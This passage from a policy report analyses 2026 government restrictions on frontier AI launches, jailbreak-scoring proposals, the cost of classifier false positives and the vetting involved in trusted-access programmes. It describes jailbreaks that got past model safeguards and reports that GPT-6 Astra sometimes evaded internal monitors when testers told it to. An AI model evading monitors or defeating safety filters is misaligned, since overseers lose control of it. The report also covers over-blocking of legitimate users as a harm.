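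Korman is right about the security work that older models can do. Fable 5's safeguards also blocked much of this work, a point joked about in the letter, so defenders lost even less. But attackers and defenders do not want quite the same things from a model. Fable 5's filters held back much of what an attacker would want but left most of its skill at understanding and rewriting code, which someone repairing a large program needs. For people doing such repairs, the next-best model was noticeably worse, even if it could have reproduced everything in Amazon's report.

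The order did more obvious harm to the partners who had been using Mythos 5. They were vetted defenders, and Amazon's finding concerned the safeguards on a different version. American partners waited two weeks to get the model back, and foreign partners waited longer, although nobody had publicly accused any of them of misusing it.

The signatories also worried that developers who had seen a rival lose its main product over code review might remove similar abilities from their own models. Moussouris said that any fix would make Fable 5 less useful to defenders, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*. Administration officials responded in part by publicly calling her a "radical Democrat", though she had helped the Defense Department create its programme for rewarding people who report flaws.

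### What allies learned

*Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) considers the shutdown from the perspective of countries without a frontier developer. Businesses and government bodies in allied countries lost Fable 5 without warning, and they usually had no claim under their contracts because Anthropic was obeying the law. Customers who used the model through a large cloud platform lost access too, since the order bound the model's supplier. Even UK AISI lost access to Mythos, according to Straight Arrow.

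Responding to the shutdown, the British MP Al Carns said hospitals, companies and researchers in his country had been using Fable 5. The former French prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity and warned that whoever controls such infrastructure can unplug it, Nolan reports.

The nineteen days offline probably did limited damage abroad, because Claude Opus 4.8 and competing models stayed available. Woodward and Rogoyski are more concerned that the United States could cut off access again. The United States and China control about 90% of the computing power used to build and run frontier models, and produce all fifty top-ranked models. When Commerce began to restore access to Mythos 5, American organisations got it first. A government that can restore access selectively can ask for something in return, such as limits on an ally's dealings with China.

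Almost no country can afford to protect itself from a shutdown by building its own frontier model. Britain is wealthy and has strong AI research, but a single frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much power as its Isambard-AI supercomputer, which draws about 5 megawatts. Woodward and Rogoyski instead recommend that governments store the weights of a good open model and own enough computers to run it for essential services, at a cost of tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars. They also recommend using more than one supplier and practising switching between them. Essential work would then continue during a shutdown, though less well.

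They also want producing countries to publish the grounds on which they would restrict a model, consult allies first, exempt allied defenders and offer remedies to those who lose access. Promises alone may not be enough. The United States stopped degrading the civilian GPS signal in 2000 but kept the ability to deny it in a crisis, and Europe still built its own satellite system, Galileo.

The June 2026 shutdown may have been an aberration, since the government relented within weeks and American companies need their foreign customers. But Woodward and Rogoyski argue that governments tend to reuse a power once they have shown that it works, though the two admit to generalising from a single case. An ally may want insurance against another shutdown even if it thinks one unlikely. Storing a model costs little compared with the harm if a hospital system or power grid lost an American service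 it depends on.

### Scoring a jailbreak

Anthropic and the administration could not agree on how bad the jailbreak was, partly because the industry had no common measure. Anthropic has since proposed one and is drafting it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It scores a jailbreak on four criteria. The last column applies them to Amazon's finding, assuming Anthropic described it accurately.

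| Criterion | A jailbreak scores high if | Amazon's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | It gives users much more than existing tools do, including weaker models | Low, because weaker models could do the same |
| Breadth | The same technique works for many kinds of attack | Low |
| Ease of weaponisation | Turning it into an attack takes little skill or effort | Unclear, because the bypass was simple but the output was mostly useful for defence |
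| Discoverability | Other people can easily find or obtain it | Probably high, because researchers found it within days |

The first criterion, the comparison with the next-best model, should come before the others. If the four scores were simply added up, a jailbreak that is easy and widely known but gives an attacker nothing new could look moderately serious, even though it adds almost no harm. Anthropic's outline does not say how to combine the scores.

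CNAS proposes a slightly different scale. It rates a jailbreak by how many kinds of request it works on, how dangerous the resulting material is, and how many people could reproduce the jailbreak. It also rates depth, which is whether the jailbreak works only for a single answer or also while the model carries out a long task as an agent. Any such scale should include depth, since the worst hacking results so far come from models that worked unsupervised for hours. UK AISI's pre-release jailbreak of Fable 5 would have scored fairly high on depth.

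Both scales leave the problem of who does the scoring. A developer would want jailbreaks of its own models to look minor, while a competitor would want them to look serious. CNAS wants CAISI and the NSA to reproduce each reported jailbreak and then try it on other companies' models. That would have been the most useful test to run on 12 June, and Anthropic's results suggest it would have shown little to gain from a shutdown.

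### A withdrawal that people could predict

CNAS outlines most of a procedure in which one standing office would receive reports of jailbreaks, check and score them, and choose a response in proportion to the score. The mildest response would be to have the developer patch the vulnerability. Officials could then ask for broader repairs to the safeguards, limit access to users who have proved their identity and, only in the worst cases, cut off public access. The government could also warn and help the likely victims of an attack without changing or restricting the model.

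A company would also need to know what it has to do to restore access to its model. Just Security's contributors wanted Commerce to explain publicly what the threat was, which steps would remove it and whether other models faced the same treatment. Mayer Brown suggests that Commerce could use an existing category of the export rules to publish a temporary control with technical thresholds that apply to every developer. After the controls ended, Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration at Commerce under President George W. Bush, similarly complained about "ad hoc, transactional policymaking".

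Two days before the order, Amodei called for mandatory testing by qualified third parties, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*. Anthropic's protest on 12 June repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process "grounded in technical facts". Rozenshtein also thinks Congress has to write the standards if officials are going to switch models on and off.

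A careful procedure takes time, which is a drawback if attackers are already using a jailbreak. Congress could allow a very short emergency order on thin evidence and require much better evidence to extend it. In the invented example from drug approval, where a day's access is worth $50 million and a disaster costs $100 billion, two days offline cost users $100 million. If a shutdown would reliably prevent the disaster, two days are worthwhile when the chance of a disaster is above 0.1%. Nineteen days cost $950 million, so the chance would have to be nearly 1%. With a 48-hour limit, the government could have acted just as fast on 12 June, but the order would have lapsed unless officials had reproduced the jailbreak and shown that weaker models could not do the same. On Anthropic's evidence, Fable 5 would have been back by the following Monday.

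## GPT-5.6: a launch held back at the government's request

On 26 June 2026, two weeks after the Commerce Department forced Claude Fable 5 offline, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models to about 20 organisations. OpenAI wanted a broad launch, but the White House asked it to start with a small group and to tell the government who was in it. Everyone else got the models on 9 July. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government has asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

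### Who asked, who tested and who approved

Two White House offices made the request, the one that handles science and technology policy and the one that the national cyber director runs. On 24 June OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed the model with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved it. The next day Altman told staff in a memo, obtained by The Information, that the government would be "approving access customer by customer".

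WIRED's *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them* reports that OpenAI sent the government a list of customers and got feedback on it. The company's executives could not explain how officials judged the names. They also said the voluntary framework Trump had ordered on 2 June did not exist yet, so officials were vetting customers more than five weeks before they had finished the rules for reviewing models.

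CAISI tested the models, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer its questions. Quartz reported that Sol, the strongest of the three models, drew scrutiny for its abilities in coding, biology and cybersecurity. Altman said that federal reviewers raised concerns for OpenAI to resolve, and that the treasury secretary, the national cyber director and Lutnick took part.

On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI a "green light". A White House official denied it, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release their models. The official was right about the executive order, which rules out licensing. But OpenAI acted as if it needed permission. Altman had told his staff that the government was approving customers, and the company did not release GPT-5.6 to the public until the talks were over.

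### The administration's reasons

Axios' source said the government stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability and officials wanted to be sure of its safeguards. DW reported that officials also worried that foreign militaries and intelligence services, including those of Russia and China, could use such models to find flaws in software.

Most of the test results support the comparison with Mythos. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that Sol completed UK AISI's 32-step network attack in 7 of 10 attempts, compared with 2 of 10 for GPT-5.5, OpenAI's previous model. Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 attempts in April. But the testing company Irregular found Sol equal to GPT-5.5 or only slightly stronger. OpenAI rated Sol "High" for hacking, one level below "Critical", because Sol could not produce a complete working attack on well-protected software by itself.

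The safeguards needed more work, because UK AISI found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of its tests, often within hours, and some worked on long agent tasks. OpenAI fixed the ones it was told about, but the institute expected more testing to turn up similar ones. OpenAI also searched for jailbreaks automatically. The best one it found let an attacker complete 10% of the tasks in a hacking benchmark at first, and none after repairs.

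These results are a good reason for a short delay, though OpenAI might have waited anyway. Four private testing companies started looking for jailbreaks on 3 June and continued for more than a month, so they were still testing on 26 June. Roytburg and Nolan (2026) report in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* that OpenAI planned two more weeks of human testing before the general launch. The government's request may therefore have delayed the launch by fewer than thirteen days.

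The decision to let the launch go ahead is hard to reconcile with the treatment of Fable 5. Commerce took Anthropic's model off the market in June over one narrow jailbreak, yet OpenAI launched Sol in July although testers had repeatedly broken its safeguards and expected to do so again. OpenAI had at least fixed the known jailbreaks before the public release, and it had cooperated from the start. But if officials applied the same safety standard to both companies, they have not explained it.

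Officials had also not publicly objected when OpenAI updated GPT-5.5-Cyber on 22 June, which Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026) describes as a rival to Mythos. OpenAI offered that model to security specialists but intended GPT-5.6 for everyone, so the officials' responses are less inconsistent than they look.

### What OpenAI changed

Altman told CNBC on launch day that OpenAI had made "many changes" during the talks, but he did not describe them (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S*). The two safety reports on the models give one clue. The summary in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), from 26 June, lists five main points, and the July version adds a sixth, that Sol's safeguards block about ten times more potentially harmful hacking activity than those on earlier models. OpenAI concedes there that this will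 inconvenience harmless users, who can retry a blocked request on a weaker model.

OpenAI probably tightened its filters during the preview, or at least decided not to loosen them before launch, but it does not credit the change to anyone. UK AISI's contribution is easier to trace than CAISI's, because OpenAI published a summary of what the British testers found and how the company responded. Without a similar account from CAISI, outsiders cannot tell whether the American review made the models safer.

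### Why hold back the cheaper models?

The government's request covered all three models. Terra, the middle one, roughly matched GPT-5.5, which the public could already use, and cost half as much. Luna was cheaper still.

| Model | Price per million tokens, input / output | Hacking puzzles, compared with GPT-5.5 | Score on a test of help for clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | About $5 / $30, judging by OpenAI's comparison with Terra | – | 51.8 |
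| GPT-5.6 Luna | $1 / $6 | Worse | 55.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | $2.50 / $15 | Better | 57.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $5 / $30 | Better, solving 96.7% | 60.5 |

OpenAI did not explain in its announcement why the limit included Terra and Luna, and the White House did not mention them in its statements to reporters. One possible reason is that a cheaper model lets an attacker make more attempts for the same money. Another is that Terra was somewhat better than GPT-5.5 at hacking puzzles, and a third is that the three models shared some filters, so an attacker could have used a public Luna to practise getting past Sol's.

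These reasons are weak for Luna, which had its own filters and was worse at hacking than GPT-5.5, a model already on sale. An attacker who couldn't get Luna could use GPT-5.5 instead. Terra might have justified a few days of checks. OpenAI rated all three new models "High" for hacking, but it had already released GPT-5.5 with the same rating.

Legitimate users had more to lose. If a company spent $1 million a month on GPT-5.5 and could have done the same work with Terra for half as much, waiting thirteen days would have cost it about $217,000. A health service using GPT-5.5 to help its doctors could have got better answers from Luna at a fifth of the price. Officials could have released Luna at once and kept the restriction on Sol without giving attackers much help.

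### Why OpenAI objected and complied

OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says government control of access should not become "the long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from ordinary users, developers, businesses, foreign partners and people who defend computer systems. OpenAI's tests suggested that Sol was better at finding and repairing flaws than at carrying out full attacks. If that is right, a delay hinders defenders more than attackers, at least until models become better at attacking.

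But Sol's advantage for defenders depended partly on safeguards that stopped attackers from using it fully, and testers were still breaking those safeguards in June. OpenAI itself said it was phasing the release partly because it was unsure what its tests had missed.

OpenAI said it complied because this was the quickest way to reach a broad launch and because it wanted to help design a repeatable process. It had also just seen what happened to Anthropic. The Next Web's *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* points out that complying would also make it harder to blame OpenAI alone if something went wrong with a model the government had helped to launch. Altman later said that government testing was good as long as the process was "understandable, fair and quick". The GPT-5.6 review was fairly quick, but customers could not tell how officials chose among them.

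### Twenty customers with a head start

According to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, OpenAI did not name the partners or say what kinds of organisations they were. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether the partners were mainly defending important systems or were simply some of OpenAI's best customers. Approved organisations could also get versions with looser safeguards.

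A company that sells software built on these models can gain a lot from early access. It can test its product, fix problems and be ready on launch day, when its competitors are just starting. Terra and Luna would also lower its costs. But a two-week difference would matter little to most businesses, and OpenAI planned to add more customers, including foreign ones, after the first week. Nobody seems to have measured how much the chosen companies gained. Their advantage would grow if every new model had a preview and the same companies were always included.

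OpenAI and the officials who commented on its list both had reasons to be partial. OpenAI could include its largest customers, and officials could favour companies they liked. The critics cited by Roytburg and Nolan warn that a system with no published criteria and no appeal makes discrimination possible. There is no public evidence that anyone discriminated in June.

How to choose partners fairly depends on what the preview is for. If it is meant to give defenders a head start, the partners should be organisations that protect many people, such as operating-system makers, hospitals and power companies. They could agree to use the model only for security work until the general launch. A bank could then repair its systems early without getting a better trading tool than its rivals.

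OpenAI also wanted to use the preview to learn whether its safeguards interfered with ordinary work. A lottery among willing customers who met basic security standards would give more representative results than a hand-picked list, and it would be fairer. Researchers could also compare the winners with the losers to estimate the value of early access.

In either case, the government could publish the criteria in advance and the partners' names after the preview ended, when spies would have less reason to target those partners. Rejected applicants should get a reason. Admitting more organisations would be fairer but riskier, as the Mythos Preview leak showed. That risk is a reason to keep previews short and to use them only for models clearly more dangerous than those already available.

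### Later launches

OpenAI's next major model, GPT-6 Astra, was the first it rated "Critical" for hacking. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company delayed the model for an unspecified time to add safeguards after the Hugging Face break-in in July. OpenAI also submitted it for government review under the August framework. The process was voluntary, but Altman said "we of course did it" (Axios, *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances*, 2026).

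OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called the review the company's "standard testing process" with the government but declined to describe it. He also said officials had not asked for any changes, according to The Next Web (2026), which considers this weak reassurance. Officials may have been satisfied with the model, or their tests may have been too shallow to find its problems. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also discloses that Astra could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers told it to try, a problem outside the scope of the order's review, which covers only hacking.

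On 3 September OpenAI released Astra to a limited set of business customers and promised it to other paying users "in the coming days". A spokesperson said the slow start would give OpenAI time to add computing power. Astra was more dangerous than GPT-5.6, but there is no sign that the government asked OpenAI to restrict the launch this time. The stronger safeguards, the existence of a framework, or both may explain the difference. Altman had predicted in July that the next review would go more smoothly.

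Later that month OpenAI pulled the release of GPT-6.1 over security worries (Hale, 2026, *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries*). UK AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra for four days in November before its launch. Reviews of Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 would be consistent with their developers' commitments. Anthropic had promised the government earlier access to its strongest models, and Google was already giving officials early access before the June order, according to a New York Times report cited in Engadget's *OpenAI launches a limited preview of GPT-5.6*. But a promise of access does not show how long a review took or what it changed.

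| Model | Government testing before general release | Delay | Changes after government testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | CAISI and UK AISI | Up to 13 days, at the US government's request | "Many", mostly undisclosed |
| GPT-6 Astra | US government, for an undisclosed period | Unspecified, by OpenAI's own decision | None requested by the US, according to Brockman |
| GPT-6.1 | Not established | OpenAI pulled the release in September | Not established |
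| GPT-6.2 Astra | UK AISI, 10–13 November; US review not established | Not established | Not established |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Not established | Not established | Not established |
| Gemini 4 | Not established | Not established | Not established |

GPT-5.6 is the only launch in the table where it is clear both how long the delay lasted and what part the government played in it. The White House could fill most of the gaps by publishing when testers received and returned each model and whether they asked for changes.

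## Refusals and identity checks: what safeguards cost legitimate users

The wait for GPT-5.6 ended for everyone on the same day, but classifiers that block harmless requests hinder users for as long as the model is on sale. They affect some users more than others. A novelist may never notice them, while someone who studies viruses may find the newest model almost useless.

### What happens to a flagged request

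Classifiers check users' requests to Claude Fable 5 and the model's answers. When the model launched in June 2026, they screened for hacking, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means using one model's answers to train another. If a classifier flagged something, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead, and the user saw a notice. Anthropic argued that this was much better for users than a refusal.

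This fallback also makes sense for safety, because an attacker who triggers it gets only what Opus 4.8 would have provided anyway. A harmless user who triggers it loses whatever Fable 5 would have done better. That may be very little for a short question, but it is more on long, complex jobs, where Anthropic said Fable 5 had its largest lead.

*10th June 2026* (Willison, 2026) quotes Anthropic's description of safeguards that made Fable 5 less effective at some AI development work without switching models or telling the user. Anthropic estimated that they would affect 0.03% of traffic. Hidden safeguards are worse for the people affected than visible ones, because a user who doesn't know an answer was weakened may spend hours looking for a mistake in their own work instead of rephrasing the request or using another model.

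### The safety margin

A classifier in effect scores how dangerous a request looks, and the developer chooses the score at which to block it. Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that it knows are probably harmless. It calls this band the "safety margin".

A request to build a chain of exploits is clearly harmful, while a request to search a program for flaws is ambiguous because attackers and defenders both do it. The classifiers block both kinds of request. They also block a safety margin of requests that only slightly resemble these. The margin catches more harmful requests that look innocent. It also limits the damage from jailbreaks, because a user whose trick gets slightly past the classifier usually gets only harmless material. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

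According to Anthropic, the jailbreak that led the government to put export controls on Fable 5 in June unlocked only routine defensive work, such as finding flaws in software. The company still trained a new classifier to block the technique. Programmers ask for similar help whenever they debug their own code, so the classifier also flags harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic acknowledged this increase but did not say how large it was.

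The extra blocking probably prevented very little harm, since Anthropic had found that much weaker models could produce the same results. Its main benefit was helping to get Fable 5 back on sale. Anthropic later relaxed the rule, and the next version, Fable 5.1, lets users search for vulnerabilities but not write exploits for them.

### Why most blocked requests are harmless

If harmful requests are rare, even an accurate classifier can block more harmless requests than harmful ones. Suppose, using invented numbers, that users send a million requests and 100 of them are harmful. A classifier that catches 99% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would block 99 harmful requests and 9,999 harmless ones. Only about one blocked request in 100 would be harmful, so a single flag is little reason to suspect a user.

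The developer can also choose a different threshold. The table adds a looser and a stricter setting for the same invented classifier.

| Setting | Harmful requests caught | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loose: catches 90%, wrongly flags 0.1% | 90 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Middle: catches 99%, wrongly flags 1% | 99 | 1 | 9,999 |
| Strict: catches 99.9%, wrongly flags 10% | 99.9 | 0.1 | 99,990 |

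Moving from the loose setting to the middle one blocks about 1,000 more harmless requests for each extra harmful request it stops, and moving from the middle setting to the strict one blocks about 100,000 more. If a wrongful block costs a user $5 in lost time, stopping each extra harmful request costs users $5,000 in the first case and $500,000 in the second. That $500,000 would be well worth paying to stop a request that might have helped someone start an epidemic, but far too much to stop someone defacing a website.

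Attackers can also try repeatedly. If each attempt independently had a 1% chance of getting through, someone who made 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The company can set a stricter threshold, which helps, and it can look for accounts that keep triggering the classifier. Finding those accounts requires keeping records of what users ask, which reduces their privacy.

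A more accurate classifier can block fewer legitimate requests while also letting fewer harmful ones through, whereas a stricter one reduces only the second kind of error. When a company announces fewer wrongful blocks, it therefore matters whether its classifier became more accurate or the company decided to block less.

### What the published figures measure

Anthropic has published several measurements for its Fable models, but none gives the share of harmless requests that the classifiers wrongly block. At launch, it said the classifiers triggered in fewer than 5% of Fable 5 sessions. That figure includes justified blocks and is an average over very different users. It could be true even if one user in 20 was interrupted in nearly every session and the rest never saw a block.

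Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that the hacking classifiers would intervene about 60% less often per session in Claude Code, its programming tool, than they did with Fable 5's earlier safeguards. Part of the drop came from a policy change that allowed searches for vulnerabilities, not from better accuracy. Fable 5.1 still passes several kinds of security work to weaker models, including penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses.

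The best evidence on coding comes from comparing Claude Mythos 5.1 with Fable 5.1, which is the same model with stricter safeguards. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding by AI agents, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. If the safeguards explain the whole gap, they prevented Fable 5.1 from completing about one in twelve of the tasks it could otherwise have completed. The effect on everyday programming may be smaller, because benchmark tasks may trigger the safeguards more often than ordinary work does.

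For the next version, Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports a much smaller gap on a test of scientific computing, with 75.3% for Mythos 5.2 and 74.6% for Fable 5.2. These results suggest that how much the safeguards reduce performance depends heavily on the kind of work. They don't show that the safeguards improved, because the two versions were compared on different tests.

All of these numbers come from the company that sells the models. Outside testers could give a fairer picture by collecting ordinary requests from programmers, nurses and biologists, having experts label them, and reporting how many each company's classifiers block.

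### Biology

At launch, Fable 5's classifiers blocked almost every question about biology. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company expected this to frustrate legitimate users but feared that the model could significantly help someone make a biological weapon.

One of Anthropic's tests shows why legitimate and dangerous uses of biology are hard to separate. Mythos-class models predicted how a genetic change would affect the outer shell of a virus used to deliver gene therapy. They did better than specialised protein models, though Anthropic had not trained them for the task. The same ability could help a medical researcher improve a treatment or an attacker design a dangerous virus. Similarly, people who make live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against.

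But the classifiers also flagged everyday questions about lab results, symptoms and schoolwork. On 7 August Anthropic announced a narrower classifier. The company had rewritten the rules for what to block, consulted experts and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, the new version sent biology questions to a weaker model about 85% less often than the old one.

The update was a large improvement for patients, students and clinicians. Its effect on safety is harder to judge, because Anthropic did not report how many dangerous requests the new classifier misses. The company said only that the classifier would "generally" still catch harmful research questions and dual-use ones, which could serve a good or a bad purpose.

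Professional researchers gained much less. Fable 5 still sent questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to Claude Opus 5, and Anthropic said Fable 5 was not yet usable for drug development. In late August, Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* confirmed that biologists and chemists were still limited to Opus models.

Some of Anthropic's own tests suggest what these researchers were missing. When its scientists compared molecular biology hypotheses without knowing which model had written them, they preferred those from Mythos over those from Opus-class models about 80% of the time. By November, the gap was small on at least one task, designing proteins that bind to a target. Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1%, and Opus 5.5 scored 82.6% with its safeguards off. Researchers who can use only the standard version of Opus may do worse.

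### Trusted access as a remedy

Companies can block fewer harmless requests by checking who is asking. Suppose that vetted professionals send only one harmful request per million, rather than the 100 in the earlier example. With the loose setting, the classifier would miss an average of 0.1 harmful requests per million, the same as the strict setting misses among the public, but it would block only 1,000 harmless requests instead of 99,990. This is the argument for trusted access, and it depends on the vetting keeping attackers out.

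OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (May 2026) described three levels of access and illustrated them with two requests. The first was for a working exploit for a published flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. GPT-5.5 refused the request under ordinary access but wrote the exploit for a vetted defender. The second request was to run the exploit against a live website. GPT-5.5 refused even for a vetted defender, while GPT-5.5-Cyber, which only a small group could use, carried out the attack on a test server.

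OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse less, and did not intend it to be significantly better at hacking. People doing authorised attacks were often limited by GPT-5.5's refusals rather than its ability.

OpenAI has since renamed its scheme Daybreak and divided it into two levels, Blue and Red. Existing GPT-5.5-Cyber customers can keep using the model for now, but OpenAI will remove it from its API on 1 February 2027. Anthropic's equivalent, the Cyber Verification Program, has three levels. It now offers Mythos models to applicants outside Project Glasswing, the scheme Anthropic used for its first Mythos model.

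| Programme and level | Main uses | Who can apply | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Defensive work, such as analysing malware and checking repairs | Individuals and organisations | None published |
| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Penetration testing and writing exploits | Organisations only | None published |
| Anthropic Defense Access | Defensive work, including confirming that a flaw is real | Individuals and organisations | Two days |
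| Anthropic Red Team Access | Penetration testing and writing exploits | Organisations only | Two weeks, though reviews are taking longer |
| Anthropic Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids | Organisations only, reviewed with the US government | None |

Approval does not remove every block. OpenAI keeps its standard safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra for Blue users, so an independent researcher with Blue access gets fewer refusals only on weaker models. In September, Anthropic (2026) told a customer by email that approved users could use a form to report requests they suspected were blocked by mistake. The company blocks ransomware development for everyone, so using the form will not lift that block.

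Anthropic has a separate Life Sciences Verification Program for biology. It enrolled its first participants in August, more than two months after Fable 5's launch, and now accepts applications for Mythos 5.2.

### What applicants have to disclose

An individual who wants Anthropic's Defense Access needs a paid account and a physical government ID, must describe their security work, and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic also asks organisations for their legal name, address and registration number, and for assurances about how they protect their accounts (*Cyber Verification Program*, 2026). The account-protection requirements become stricter on 15 December.

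Red Team Access requires much more, including background checks on staff. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation must be at least a year old, employ at least two testers with professional certificates, and provide either a client reference or a redacted report or contract.

Individuals applying to OpenAI for restricted access must be at least 18, have an eligible paid plan, pass an identity check and own a physical security key, a small device that proves who is signing in. The key makes it harder for a criminal to take over an approved account. But OpenAI warns that applicants who lose all their sign-in methods and recovery keys could permanently lose their accounts.

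Identity checks create a privacy risk, because applicants have to trust the security of the companies that can access their records. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* says that an outside company, Persona, holds the photographs of applicants' faces and documents. Anthropic can look at the records when necessary, for example to review an appeal, but says it does not copy the images or use them to train models.

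An anonymous article on longform.social makes more serious allegations about OpenAI's identity checks. It says that Persona compares users' selfies with the faces of public figures and keeps rejected applicants' data for an unclear length of time. It also notes that Persona runs a separate platform for governments, but says it has not proved a link between the two. These claims are weak evidence of wrongdoing, but publishing a deletion date for rejected applicants' data would answer part of the complaint.

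### Keeping records of what users ask

When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it also began keeping all requests to its Mythos-class models and their answers for 30 days. TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic launches derivative version of Mythos model with Claude Fable 5* reports that this overrode contracts in which Anthropic had promised to keep nothing. Customers had to accept this even if they never asked about hacking or biology.

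Anthropic wanted the records to detect attacks spread over many requests and to correct false positives. It promised not to train models on them, to log every time an employee looked at them, and to delete them after 30 days in almost all cases. Even so, someone who broke into Anthropic's systems during those 30 days could steal a bank's or hospital's confidential information.

After complaints from customers, Anthropic designed a system in which businesses keep the records on cloud servers they control and normally do any human review themselves. Until it is ready, eligible customers can use Fable 5.1 with no retention. In April, according to Anthropic's *Cyber Use Case*, organisations with a no-retention agreement could not join the cyber programme. Those with an exemption can now join for work on their own systems. Independent researchers have no comparable option because the new system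 is for enterprises.

### Rejections and appeals

Some applicants get approved easily. AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter, describes a case in which Anthropic's safeguards blocked a researcher in the morning and the company granted approval within three hours. According to the newsletter, the block was right, and the company favoured people whose published work was tied to a particular organisation. This is only one example, but Anthropic's requirements for its higher levels are consistent with that preference.

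A rejected applicant has few ways to challenge the decision. In August, OpenAI said its verification "does not support retries or appeals". By November, applicants could try again if the website offered them another attempt, but OpenAI still says that support staff cannot overrule or explain a decision.

The company removed Blue access from some individuals because of a technical fault in its verification process, then asked them to reapply with no guarantee of getting it back.

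Users have described other problems on OpenAI's forum. In *Trusted Access for Cyber Failed Verification after Persona verification*, a user approved in April says their work email account could not meet the new security rules. At the suggestion of support staff, the user opened a personal account and passed the identity check, but OpenAI's system rejected the application. Alenezi, in *Issue with ID/Passport Verification for TAC*, reports repeated failures despite being a certified bug bounty hunter, someone companies pay to find flaws in their software. People who get approved have little reason to post, so these complaints do not show how common such problems are.

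Anthropic lets rejected applicants reapply after seven days and suggests sending stronger evidence. This is better than a final rejection, but Anthropic still decides each time and can withdraw access at its sole discretion. It could give applicants a short reason for a rejection and have a different employee review disputed cases. A reason such as "we could not confirm your certificate" would not help an attacker, although others might.

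The blogger Helton, in *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, compares these programmes to the checks banks make on their customers. Banks make many of those checks because the law requires them, but AI companies have written most of their own rules. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes the result as a new centre of power in the security industry.

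### Who is left out

Independent researchers can get the basic level of access from either company, but not the levels for authorised attacks. A skilled person who works alone may therefore have less access than a less skilled employee of a large firm. The companies reason that an organisation can supervise its staff and has more to lose if someone misuses the model. That reasoning is sound on average, but the restriction excludes some people who regularly find serious flaws.

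Students have a harder time getting access because they are still building the record that would show they are trustworthy. OpenAI rejects anyone under 18, and users on Anthropic's free plan do not qualify. A university can apply to Anthropic as an organisation, so students might get access through their university if it is willing to take responsibility for them. Similarly, a principal investigator at an academic or nonprofit institution has to apply for Anthropic's discounted plan for scientists and can then add the rest of the lab.

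Volunteer software maintainers are better off than in April, when Anthropic alone chose who could use Mythos Preview. They can now apply for Defense Access themselves. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) also announced a $35 million fund for open-source security. OpenAI has promised $1 billion in credits to defenders, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI puts its money where its mouth is*. Maintainers can request some of these credits through OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits*, though they may not receive any. The money helps, but applying takes time, which maintainers are also short of.

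People in poorer countries face several of these obstacles at once. A paid plan and a security key cost a larger share of their income, and Daybreak is not available in every region. Anthropic accepts physical government IDs from most countries, but not digital or temporary paper IDs. Only American organisations could use Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 when it launched. The hospitals and local governments that these people protect may also have fewer other defences.

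About 2,000 organisations and workspaces had joined Daybreak when TechRadar reported on it. Anthropic had estimated in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would need the most advanced tools. On that estimate, Daybreak had reached at most about 1% of them. Many defenders, however, can do their work with the ordinary models.

The checks also do less to stop the most capable attackers than to stop amateurs and ordinary criminals. A foreign intelligence service can set up a real company, wait a year and hire certified testers, which a student cannot do. Companies therefore still need to watch what approved users do.

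### A filtered release or a later one

Anthropic's main defence of its strict classifiers is that without such a broad biology filter, it would have held Fable 5 back for weeks or months while it built a better filter. During that time, biologists would have had to use an Opus model anyway, and everyone else would have had to wait for Fable 5 too.

In the earlier invented example, a day's access to a model is worth $50 million. If strict filters destroyed 5% of that value but let the company launch 30 days sooner, users would gain about $1.4 billion. Even if the filters destroyed half the value, users would still gain $750 million. The argument for an early release with crude filters is therefore strong, provided the filters stop serious misuse.

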